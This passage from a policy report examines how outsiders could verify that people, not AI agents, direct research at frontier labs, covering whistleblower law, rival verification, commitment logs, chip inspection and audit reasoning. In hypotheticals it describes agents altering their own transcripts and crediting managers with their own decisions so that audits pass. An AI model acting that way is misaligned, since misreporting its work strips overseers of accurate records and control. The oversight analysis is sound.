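Birch could comply with any of these rules without giving its staff more say over the research. Its agents could decide how to use every hour that a cap allowed, and during a delay Birch could leave the decisions to an older model. A cap might even make it more important to know who decides, because a lab that could run only 10 large experiments instead of 40 would depend more on whoever picked the 10. Auditors enforcing a cap would already be sorting the lab's jobs, so recording who or what proposed each one would add little to their work.

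## Whistleblowers and staff who speak in public

At Birch, the invented lab whose staff accept nearly every AI recommendation, a log can show that a manager approved six training runs in one afternoon. Her colleagues may know that she never opened the agents' memos on those runs, because she told them over lunch. They may also know that she read every memo until March, when the number of runs doubled. Outsiders can learn this only from someone who works there, and that person may lose their job for telling them.

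### What insiders know that records leave out

Meeting minutes might record that the research leads "discussed and approved" a large training run. Someone who was there could report that the discussion lasted two minutes, that one lead read out the agent's recommendation and that nobody suggested an alternative. Objections are even less likely to be recorded. If a researcher warns that test questions have leaked into the training data, and her manager replies that there is no time to check, she may be the only person who could tell an outsider that anyone tried to stop the run.

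Accounts from staff help most when they include details that somebody can check. If an employee names the run, says when it was approved and repeats what the manager said about it, an official knows which logs and messages to ask for. The official can do little with a general complaint such as "nobody here reads anything anymore". Staff can also give these details to auditors in private interviews, but only at labs that let auditors in.

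### The price of speaking at OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused in 2024 to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. The company said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and it released former staff from the promise unless it was mutual.

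In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. OpenAI's retreat dealt with part of the first complaint. The second matters more here because no law requires managers to understand the experiments they approve.

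Staff still have reasons to keep quiet. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, refers to AI companies' alleged use of severance and non-disclosure agreements that discourage reports to the government. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that the difficulty of proving retaliation itself discourages the remaining staff from speaking up.

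### Who can report under California law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which makes labs summarise their internal risks, also protects staff who report problems. A lab may not use a contract or policy to stop "covered employees" from reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act, or punish them for doing so. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate.

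Large labs must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for these employees. The lab has to send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. A board would therefore hear if several people complained that staff were approving work without reading it, but outsiders would hear only if the lab told them.

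An employee who claims retaliation must show that her report probably contributed to the lab's decision to punish her. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This would help the employee in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's executive, where the company gives an unrelated reason for its decision, if SB 53 covered the person and the subject of her report.

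The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is the uncertainty about whom they cover. A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risk. The researchers and engineers who run experiments are the people most likely to notice that agents are choosing which ones to run, but they can't be sure that either reading includes them.

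California's AI law doesn't extend its whistleblower protections to contractors, whom labs often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. The law also doesn't protect outside evaluation firms from retaliation, so a firm that reports a lab to the state could immediately lose its access.

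California's older whistleblower law protects any employee, covered or not, who reports a violation of SB 53 to the government. The state's fine for retaliation under that law is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue at which a lab counts as large. A lawsuit may deter a lab more, since a court can award damages and order the lab to stop retaliating.

### Whether unread approvals are a protected subject

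Suppose an engineer at Birch discovers that managers approve large training runs without reading the memos. Whether she can safely report this depends mostly on what Birch has promised in public.

SB 53 requires large labs to follow their own published safety frameworks. If Birch had promised a specific check, as Alder did, skipping it would violate the law, and the engineer could report the violation even if she were not a covered employee. But Birch promised only "appropriate human oversight", so the engineer would have to argue that unread approvals fall short of it. Although she needs only reasonable cause to believe they do, a cautious lawyer might still advise her to keep quiet.

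She would have a stronger case if Birch had claimed that its catastrophic risk was low because staff carefully review every large run, since the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would then apply. The Institute for Law & AI describes this as the first time that employees have been protected for correcting what labs say about their safety frameworks, though only if they go to officials, not the public.

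If Birch had made no relevant promises or claims, she would be protected only if she were a covered employee and believed that approving memos unread posed a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. The threshold, as for the labs' own summaries, is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. This practice could make a model more likely to escape control, but she would struggle to say which model, when and with what result. A lab can therefore reduce what its staff may safely report by making vaguer promises, which is another reason for outsiders to prefer frameworks that name specific checks.

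A protected report might still achieve little. According to the Institute, the attorney general has no clear mandate to act if the lab hasn't broken a law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect whistleblowers who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger wouldn't have to involve a broken law or 50 deaths. Federal law has long applied this standard to government employees, and Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. They say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the July break-in at Hugging Face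 and warned a government body.

The engineer at Birch would have a better case under this bill, but she would still have to describe a specific danger. Saying "We've stopped understanding our research" might not be enough. She could instead report that agents rewrote the filter that keeps dangerous material out of the next model's training data, that nobody reviewed the change, and that her manager refused to delay the training run. In practice, the bill would protect staff more reliably if they reported a particular consequence of losing human direction than if they reported only the loss.

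The bill would cover former employees and contractors. Someone who lost a job could get it back with double the lost pay, and no contract could sign these rights away or force the dispute into arbitration. The bill would protect reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but not to the press or the public. It would have protected Kokotajlo if he had gone to a senator, but it probably wouldn't have settled his dispute with OpenAI, which was about warning the public.

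Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November 2026. Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues consider the best chance of a vote. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiations on the final defence bill are under way.

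Another bill could weaken California's protections. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of a lawmaker who co-wrote it. If SB 53's duties disappeared, staff could no longer report violations of them, so the federal rules would need equivalent duties and protections.

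### Europe and the labs' own channels

The European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool in November 2025 that lets people report breaches of the AI Act anonymously. Since August 2026 the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches. It covers employees, contractors, former staff, and relatives who might suffer reprisals. California has no similar protection for relatives, which the Institute for Law & AI thinks could strongly discourage reports, because spouses in the Bay Area often both work in AI. The directive also protects people who go public, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

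A researcher in San Francisco could use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, but would probably have trouble enforcing a European protection against a Californian employer. She would also need to connect what she saw to a breach of EU law. Approvals given without reading the work might count as a breach if they undermined a lab's duty to assess systemic risks, but the Commission hasn't tested that argument.

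| Route | Who can use it | Who can receive the report | Does it cover approvals that nobody reads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's own protections | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | If they create a catastrophic risk or violate SB 53 |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | Government and law enforcement agencies, managers, some colleagues | If they break a law, including SB 53's rule that large labs follow their own frameworks |
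| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, some colleagues | If the lab fails to respond to a specific danger they create |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and others with a work connection | The lab, national authorities, EU bodies and, in limited cases, the public | If they breach the AI Act |

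Labs also make their own promises to staff. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In that month's version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report the company for breaking the policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. These promises can cover more than the law does, since a lab can invite reports about anything. But the lab also decides who investigates and can rewrite the policy. It could give outsiders some evidence to judge if it published each year how many reports it received about human oversight and what it changed as a result.

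### What staff said openly in 2026

Some staff have publicly described the loss of understanding. Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code anymore, wrote that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work that models drive, and that they increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" wrote that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of Astra, the company's most capable released model, to read what the first one produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

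Bodkin and colleagues cite a post by Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, about the steps by which organisations adopt AI. Cherny placed Anthropic on the third step and "pushing toward 4". On the third step, development is automated and people intervene only when something looks wrong. On the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents itself.

Selsam's remark about his own habits is fairly strong evidence, because he knows whether he reads code and the admission flatters neither him nor OpenAI. His claim about researchers in general is weaker, because he sees some teams and only hears about others. None of the three described a particular decision that nobody understood, so an outsider can't check their posts against a lab's records. Cherny's post is the most direct about who starts the work, but he has a product to promote, and he describes a step his company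 is still pushing towards.

Resignations are harder to interpret. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had left before his equity vested and had warned that AI could kill all humans. Giving up money is a good sign that someone is sincere, but a warning about what AI might do is little evidence of who chose Anthropic's recent experiments. To find that out, an official would have to ask Coxon which decisions he saw, who made them and whether anyone objected.

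In the July letter, more than 1,300 lab employees claimed that their companies are close to fully automating AI research. The Institute for Progress notes that the letter gives no specific justification for this claim. Many employees may also have signed because of what colleagues told them, so the signatures can't be counted as independent observations. Still, outsiders should find the concern hard to dismiss when so many insiders were willing to sign the letter.

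Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists the public as a recipient of protected reports. Staff who post about their work therefore depend on other laws, their contracts and their employer's tolerance. Public statements will probably come mostly from people who are senior, popular or about to leave, and from labs that tolerate such statements. If a lab's staff post nothing, the lab may be well run or the staff may be afraid to speak.

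### Fewer people who could speak

Automation can weaken this check even if nobody changes the law. Suppose that humans have stopped directing the research at a lab, that n people know it, and that each of them independently has a chance p of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each informed person has a 5% chance of speaking up, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With five people, it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. To keep the chance at 64%, each of the five would need an 18.5% chance of speaking up, almost four times as high. The 5% and the group sizes are assumptions, since nobody has good data on how often lab staff report such things.

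Silence from a small group is also less reassuring than silence from a large one. Suppose an outsider starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that people no longer direct the research. She assumes that nobody raises a false alarm and that, if human direction has lapsed, each person who could speak has an independent 5% chance of doing so. If 20 people could have spoken and none did, she should lower her estimate to 26%. If only five could have spoken, she should lower it only to 44%.

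In practice, colleagues' chances of reporting aren't independent, because they face the same pressures. They saw the same executive lose her job, signed the same contracts and may hold shares in the same company before its stock-market listing. Shared fear removes much of the advantage of a large staff. If the mood at a lab is equally likely to be open, with each person having a 10% chance of reporting, or fearful, with nobody reporting, the average chance is still 5%. But the probability of at least one report falls from 64% to 44% with 20 people, and from 23% to 20% with five.

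Colleagues can also encourage one another to speak. When one person speaks out without suffering for it, others are more likely to follow, and signing a letter with 1,300 others is safer than reporting alone. Someone in a group of five may feel more responsible for reporting than someone in a group of 20 who assumes that another person will do it. But a member of a small group is easier to identify. If a report describes a meeting that only five people attended, the lab has only five suspects, even if the reporting channel is anonymous.

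Whistleblowing depends on how many people know what happens inside the lab, and that number can fall while headcount stays the same. If 50 researchers each see only what their own agents do, they may all be unaware that managers have stopped reading the memos. Staff who no longer understand the research can say so, but they may be unable to point to a specific danger, which whistleblower laws require.

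From January 2027, California's attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised totals of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The totals won't identify a lab where humans no longer direct the research, but a total of zero would suggest that staff don't know about the channel, don't trust it or don't think it covers what they see.

### Mistaken and self-interested reports

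An honest employee can misread what she sees. She might see her manager approve a run four minutes after the agent's memo arrived and assume the approval was a formality, without knowing that the manager had designed the run the week before and had already seen the results.

If each of a lab's 500 employees has a 1% chance in a given year of wrongly reporting that humans have lost control of the research, the chance of at least one such report is over 99%, even if people direct everything. One vague complaint from a big lab is therefore weak evidence. Three detailed accounts from people on different teams who haven't spoken to each other are much stronger evidence.

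Some people who report will have something to gain. A researcher who lost an argument over computing power might say the agents made the decision, and someone who has joined a rival might want their former employer investigated. Staff who hold shares have an incentive to protect the company, especially before it goes public. Such motives are a reason to check a claim more carefully, but a person with a grudge may be the only one willing to describe what happened.

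The law can protect people who make honest mistakes without requiring anyone to believe them. SB 53 does this imperfectly because it sets different standards for reporting and for protection. A covered employee can use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but the ban on retaliation applies only if she had reasonable cause to believe it. If the lab identified and punished her, she could lose her case even though she had used the channel properly. A small amendment could apply the good-faith standard to both. This would matter most to staff who suspect that nobody is directing the research but can't see enough of it to be sure.

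## How rivals could check one another

A whistleblower's account may be enough for a journalist to publish a story or for an official to open an investigation, but a competitor would want better evidence before it slowed its own research. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented labs, agree that people will choose every large experiment, which slows both labs' research. If Birch secretly lets its agents choose, Alder falls behind and gets nothing in return.

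How sure Alder needs to be depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that Birch keeps the agreement, B Alder's benefit if both labs keep it, and L Alder's loss if Alder alone does. Compared with ignoring the agreement, keeping it pays off for Alder only if:

pB > (1 − p)L, which means p > L / (B + L)

If falling behind would hurt Alder nine times as much as a joint slowdown would help it, Alder needs to be at least 90% sure that Birch is honest. If Alder starts out 50% sure and honest labs always pass the check, a pass would raise that to 90% only when the check catches at least 89% of cheats. A check that caught 60% would be useful to a newspaper, but it would leave Alder only 71% sure.

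Alder would probably also get less access than an auditor, because Birch's research plans are what a competitor would most like to copy. Competition law can treat an exchange of confidential plans, or a joint decision to hold products back, as collusion, so both labs' lawyers would probably want a government's approval first. If the labs are in rival countries, the records may also cover military or intelligence work. Governments believe that the openness needed to show compliance makes them less secure, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls the transparency-security tradeoff.

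### Separate reports and a shared referee

The labs could start by agreeing on definitions and each publishing its own figures. A rival can learn more from these figures than the public can. Suppose one lab, Birch, reports that its 40 research leads personally chose 5,000 experiments last quarter. That is 125 each, or about two every working day. If the leads at a rival lab, Alder, need a full day to choose one well, Alder has reason to doubt the report. But if Birch reported only 2,000 of the experiments and left out the other 3,000, Alder would see nothing odd.

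Catching that requires someone to look at the records the labs won't show each other. A trusted third party could have access to both labs' logs, approvals and staff, and publish only whether each lab had kept the agreement. METR has come closest to this role. It used the internal models of four competing labs for a single report, but it was assessing risk, not checking whether the labs had kept an agreement with each other.

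A pass-or-fail verdict on Birch reveals almost nothing about its research, but Alder can't check the reasoning behind it. It would help if the labs wrote the test together beforehand. For example, the referee might pick 30 large experiments at random and fail a lab if more than two weren't chosen by a person who could explain the choice. Alder would be good at helping to write Birch's test because it knows how it would cheat on one.

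If a quarter of Birch's experiments had no such person, Birch would have only about a 1% chance of passing. A careful lab that lapsed on 2% of its experiments would fail about 2% of the time, but if the referee tested five such labs every quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be more than one in three. A single failed test therefore shouldn't end the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the verifier could respond to ambiguous findings by asking for clarification, opening a focused investigation, demanding more intrusive checks in one area, or requiring a temporary pause of some computing clusters.

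### What an average hides

Labs that won't accept a referee's judgment of each lab might still agree to publish an average across labs, like the industry-wide totals that Chan and colleagues suggest for sensitive figures.

Suppose five labs report the share of their large experiments that agents chose without any human decision. Four report 15% and one reports 90%. The average is 30%, the same as if all five had reported 30%. The median is 15%, which hides the outlier. If the average were weighted by computing power and the outlier had 5% of the total, the published figure would be 18.75%.

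Each lab can also subtract its own figure from the total to work out the average of the others. A lab at 15% would find that the other four average 33.75%, which could mean that one has handed over far more than the rest or that all four have handed over about a third. The lab at 90% would find that the others average 15%. The average is most useful to the lab that has handed over the most, because it learns that its competitors have handed over much less. The average doesn't fully hide that lab's figure, since the other four could pool theirs and work it out.

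Publishing how many labs are above an agreed limit, such as 50%, would be better. Each careful lab would then know that one of the other four was above the limit, and could refuse to continue until the referee resolved the problem. But this assumes that the lab at 90% reports 90%. If it reported 15%, the average would be 15% and no lab would appear to be above the limit, so someone still has to check the underlying records.

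### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A lab can give a rival proof that its records haven't changed without letting the rival read them. The method uses what Harack and colleagues call cryptographic commitments, short strings that a computer calculates from a file and that don't reveal the file's contents. Anyone with the file can calculate the string again, but changing even one word of the file produces a different string.

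Every evening, Birch could calculate a string from that day's approvals and agent logs, together with the previous day's string, and send it to Alder. Alder would learn nothing about Birch's research from the string. In March, an auditor could repeat the calculation using Birch's file for 14 January. If Birch had since added a sign-off for a run that began without one, the strings from 14 January onwards wouldn't match the ones Alder kept, so Birch couldn't backdate an approval without being detected.

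The strings show only that a record hasn't changed since Birch sent them. If a manager signs a memo without reading it, the record still passes the check. An agent could also alter its own transcript before Birch sends the strings in the evening, and sending them hourly would leave less time for this but wouldn't prevent it. Nor can the strings reveal experiments that Birch ran elsewhere and so never logged.

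### Inspecting the chips

To rule out unlogged experiments, an inspector would need to account for the computers themselves. Most research on how to do this concerns agreements between countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of its researchers' work says that governments that agreed to halt or limit AI development would need to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. The underlying report, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), assumes that governments are strongly committed to cooperating. It adds that many of the same methods would work for domestic rules.

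*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an early scheme for checking compliance with rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally log a fingerprint of the model weights they hold. The lab would keep a transcript of each run, detailed enough for inspectors to confirm that the declared training produced those weights. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

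Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country had a million chips and used 2,000 of them for a forbidden run, a sample of about 1,150 would have a 90% chance of including at least one of the 2,000. If the run used 20,000 chips, a sample of about 115 would give the same chance. Sampling works best against big runs, and it works only if the chips' logs are hard to fake.

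Baker and colleagues extend the idea to models in use as well as in training. A verifier has to confirm that a lab did the computing it declared, that this computing followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will choose whichever of these checks is easiest to evade, so a system with a 95% chance of catching a violation in three of them and a 40% chance in the other is only about 40% reliable.

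The paper proposes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle be enough on its own. The last column of the table gives this report's assessment of how much each layer could reveal about whether humans direct the research, a question the paper doesn't cover.

| Layer | How it works | How ready it was in 2025 | Could it show who directs the research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Some features existed, with serious security problems unsolved | It could show what agents ran and wrote |
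| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with what the lab declared | Needed development and testing | Much the same |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices check that declared uses add up to the total | Needed development and testing | No |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon, with uncertain results | Yes, if staff know and speak |
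| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon, with uncertain results | Yes, if staff are honest |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use in other fields | Perhaps, but others can't easily check it |

Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that countries couldn't yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They are more hopeful about devices outside the chips than about new features inside them. The devices might take as little as several months of focused work, while the features would take years to reach enough chips. They also propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. A lab would send in its encrypted data, the centre would use the commitment strings to confirm that the lab had used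 this data, and the other side would receive only the test results. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that such tools could make agreements credible without exposing anyone's secrets.

The hardware still seemed some way off a year later. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommended that the US government and industry set up a consortium to build prototypes, places to test them and a first fully verifiable data centre. This suggests that few, if any, such data centres were already running.

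### Checking computation when the question is who decided

Even if all this equipment worked perfectly, it would mostly verify what the chips did. Baker and colleagues limit their paper to rules expressible as measurable properties of models, data and code, and they treat writing good rules as a separate, unsolved problem. Whether people choose the experiments isn't such a property, because the models, data and code can be identical no matter who chose.

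The sensor-based methods are designed to detect activities that use thousands of chips for months, and their developers warn that small-scale use could hide within the sensors' margin of error. A 1% error on a cluster of 100,000 chips would leave 1,000 chips unaccounted for. If an agent needs 10 GPU-hours to decide which model to train next, agents running on those chips could make 100 such decisions an hour.

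*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers the possibility that countries might ban using AI for research that could set off uncontrolled AI development. It leaves how to detect violations to future work, but suggests that chips might need licences that detect unauthorised code. However, a lab's research agent and a customer's coding assistant can be the same model running the same software, so a licence that blocked the agent but allowed the assistant would have to distinguish them by the purpose of the work.

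Blocking training wouldn't ensure that humans direct the research either. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests, among other measures, wiping chips' memory every few minutes so that a lab can't save a newly trained model. The author guesses that labs would need at least a year to find a way around this, unless AI was rapidly speeding up their research. An agreement on human direction would be meant for exactly that situation. Even while training was blocked, AI agents could keep planning experiments to run once it resumed.

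Rivals would therefore have to settle for a proxy, something they can check that usually goes along with human direction. They could limit the computing power that runs internal agents, but Birch might meet that limit more easily than Alder, whose careful researchers ask for more analyses. They could also require a human to sign off before every large run and record the approval in a log that nobody can rewrite, but Birch's managers could comply by signing memos they hadn't read. If the agreement also limited each person to, say, three approvals a month, Birch would at least need more managers, and each would have more time to read.

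The sign-off is the better proxy because it concerns a decision, but someone has to test whether approval is more than a formality. The referee could interview a random sample of the people who signed, without notice. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the quickest layers of verification to set up, and these layers are also the best suited to this question. But Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement could rely on staff testimony alone, because people can be unreliable and access to them creates security risks. Rival governments would have particular reason to worry, since each could coach its own researchers.

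Rivals could also agree to do less computing, instead of requiring that humans direct the research. That may be the more sensible agreement for a slowdown or a pause, since it is easier to count chips than to check who makes the decisions. But the labs would have to give up more. They would more readily accept a rule that lets research continue as long as people direct it, although they would find that rule much harder to verify.

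### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

People who study AI agreements often look to nuclear safeguards, and Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from one the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses. Countries declare their nuclear material and facilities, and the agency's inspectors check whether the declarations are correct and complete. If a country refuses to cooperate, others can presume it has something to hide. The agency reports apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council, but doesn't punish anyone itself.

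Much of this carries over to chips, which are also physical, expensive and made by few companies, but it carries over badly to decisions. If several kilograms of plutonium are missing, inspectors have found the danger they were looking for, because nobody can make a plutonium bomb without plutonium. If a thousand chips are unaccounted for, they might have been idle, serving customers or running AI agents that chose a lab's next model. Even if every chip is accounted for, agents may still have made all the research decisions.

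Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium without learning how to design a warhead. Inspectors at an AI lab, however, would have to understand the details of an experiment to judge whether a manager had good reasons for approving it, and those details are what the lab most wants to protect. A neutral data centre could run a fixed test on encrypted records, but judging whether the manager's reasons were her own would be much harder to automate.

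The computing needed for a given AI capability halves every year or so, unlike the amount of material needed for a bomb. Baker and colleagues accept that violations will get easier over time, and see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against the rest.

Anthropic prefers to cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles helped make the treaty possible. That is a good argument for developing verification tools before anyone has agreed to use them. Missiles are easier to check than AI research because they stay in place long enough to be counted, yet the treaty still collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of building a missile the treaty banned.

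### What the labs have offered so far

Anthropic cited the treaty in June 2026, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading labs verifiably did the same. It wrote that a credible pause would also need terms for what triggers it, what lifts it and who settles disputes. It distinguished verifying that a rival has stopped, which is a higher standard, from detecting that one has carried on. It said earlier verification regimes took decades to build and "we don't have that long."

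Nobody could yet meet the offer's condition, so the offer committed Anthropic to very little. The company did promise to help build the verification systems, hold discussions with other AI companies and policymakers, and publish the results. By August, according to Fist and colleagues, current or former leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also suggested that they would support managing the pace of AI development.

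The promises Anthropic and OpenAI made in September to admit embedded evaluators are more concrete, but they don't give either lab access to the other. OpenAI will learn from METR's work at Anthropic only what METR can publish. The two labs could learn more from these arrangements by having their evaluators answer the same question, such as how many large training runs began without prior human approval. The labs could also begin exchanging commitment strings, which would require no new chips and reveal no research.

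Chinese and American labs would each have less reason to trust an evaluator from the other country. Fist and colleagues want the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them. The two governments would have to decide early whether the guidelines limit the computing power used for AI research or require people to direct that research, because inspectors would need very different access in each case.

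## Weighing the checks together

A verifier who had tried every check would still have only partial evidence, such as figures from the lab's rating of its own work, a redacted audit, a few examinations of staff, a computing log and perhaps a worried employee's account. Financial auditors also have to judge a company from a fraction of its records, and in the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes detailed rules for how they do this at public companies. Under its standard on evidence, *AS 1105*, information that contradicts a company's managers counts as evidence, as does information that supports them. Under the same standard, gathering more evidence of the same type can't make up for its poor quality.

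### An order of work

Access to the lab is scarce, so a verifier should work out what to look for before she uses it.

1. Fix the claim. "People direct our research" is too vague to test. The verifier should split it into the four claims about aims, decisions, understanding and the power to stop, and name the period and the work they cover. Before she sees any evidence, she should write down what would make her reject them.
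2. Read the published figures. For each one, she should ask whether it would look different if agents directed the research, and give it little weight if it wouldn't. PCAOB also expects auditors to test whether a company's own information is accurate, complete and detailed enough for the purpose.
3. Look for conflicts between sources. OpenAI says its people judge which ideas and results to pursue, yet one of its researchers says that staff are losing the ability to take ownership of work that models drive. Both could be right about different teams, but an outsider can't tell without looking.
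4. Spend the inside access on those conflicts. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that an AAL-2 audit, the lowest level likely to test the claim properly, would cost about $1 million or more. The verifier should still save some time for a random sample, because auditors can't assume that items they picked for looking suspicious are typical of the rest.
5. Report the result with a level of confidence and an expiry date.

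A verifier who looks for conflicts may start to see them where none exist. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's revised standard on fraud addresses both this danger and its opposite by requiring auditors to design tests that favour neither evidence for the managers' claims nor evidence against them (*ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet*, 2025).

### Four passes at Cedar

Cedar, a third invented lab, claims that its people direct its research. It started 24 large training runs between July and September. An outside verifier starts out 70% sure the claim is true, based on what she knows of similar labs.

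She plans four checks. She will compare Cedar's published figures with its records, match approvals to the computing log, question managers about runs they approved, and use an AI tool to search the agents' transcripts for unapproved decisions. She estimates that a lab would pass any one check 95% of the time if its people direct the research, and 60% of the time if they don't, since approval in name only produces much the same paperwork.

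Cedar passes the first check. Out of 1,000 labs like Cedar, people would direct the research at 700, and 665 of those would pass. Of the other 300, 180 would pass. The verifier's belief should therefore rise to:

665 / (665 + 180) = 79%

Cedar then passes the other three. If the checks are independent, she can multiply the chances of passing each one:

(0.70 × 0.95⁴) / (0.70 × 0.95⁴ + 0.30 × 0.60⁴) = 0.570 / 0.609 = 94%

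Before she publishes that figure, she asks where each check got its information. After every large run, an agent at Cedar writes a record of who proposed the run, what the alternatives were and why the manager approved it. Cedar calculated its published figures from these records. The verifier used them to interpret the approvals, the managers reread them before their examinations, and the AI tool used them to decide which transcripts to open. If the agent had credited managers with its own ideas, Cedar could still have passed all four checks. Because the checks share this source, they in effect count as one, and her confidence should stay near 79%.

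A former researcher has also told her that agents usually decided what to train next, but the records credit managers with every run. The researcher's account is too vague to change her estimate much, but it suggests where to look. She has enough access left to trace all 24 runs rather than a sample. For each run, she finds the earliest mention of the idea in the original messages and logs, then questions the manager about it without notice. Cedar passes again. She also learns that the researcher left in March, before Cedar began requiring managers to write their own plans.

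This check doesn't depend on the agent's records, so it counts as a second independent pass and raises her belief to 85%, whereas the three repeated checks had barely raised it.

The 95% and 60% are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the 60%. If only 20% of labs without human direction could pass a check, a single pass would raise her belief from 70% to 92%. Passes on four independent checks of the weaker kind would raise it only slightly higher, so a verifier with limited time should usually improve one check before adding another.

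### Why a second AI reader adds little

Cedar might offer to have a second model check the records its agent wrote. This would help less than it seems, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

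Using another kind of AI may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a different type of AI judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper tested only two decision models, which it says is too few to generalise from.

Checking that the AI judges' errors look uncorrelated in pairs isn't enough either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof that correlations between pairs of judges don't determine how often all the judges are wrong together. For example, suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. All three could be wrong in one case out of eight, as if they were fully independent, or in one case out of four. A verifier should instead plant known errors in the records and count how many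 get past every judge.

Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed that, in theory, several results from one unreliable instrument can sometimes support a hypothesis more than results from several independent ones. Their model treats a faulty instrument as one that gives random answers, so an instrument that keeps giving the same answer is probably working. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2022) shows that independent sources regain their advantage if faulty ones are consistently biased, although partial independence complicates the result. An agent that credited managers with its own ideas would probably do so consistently, so agreement among Cedar's records is little reason to trust them.

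### How a lab could pass without human direction

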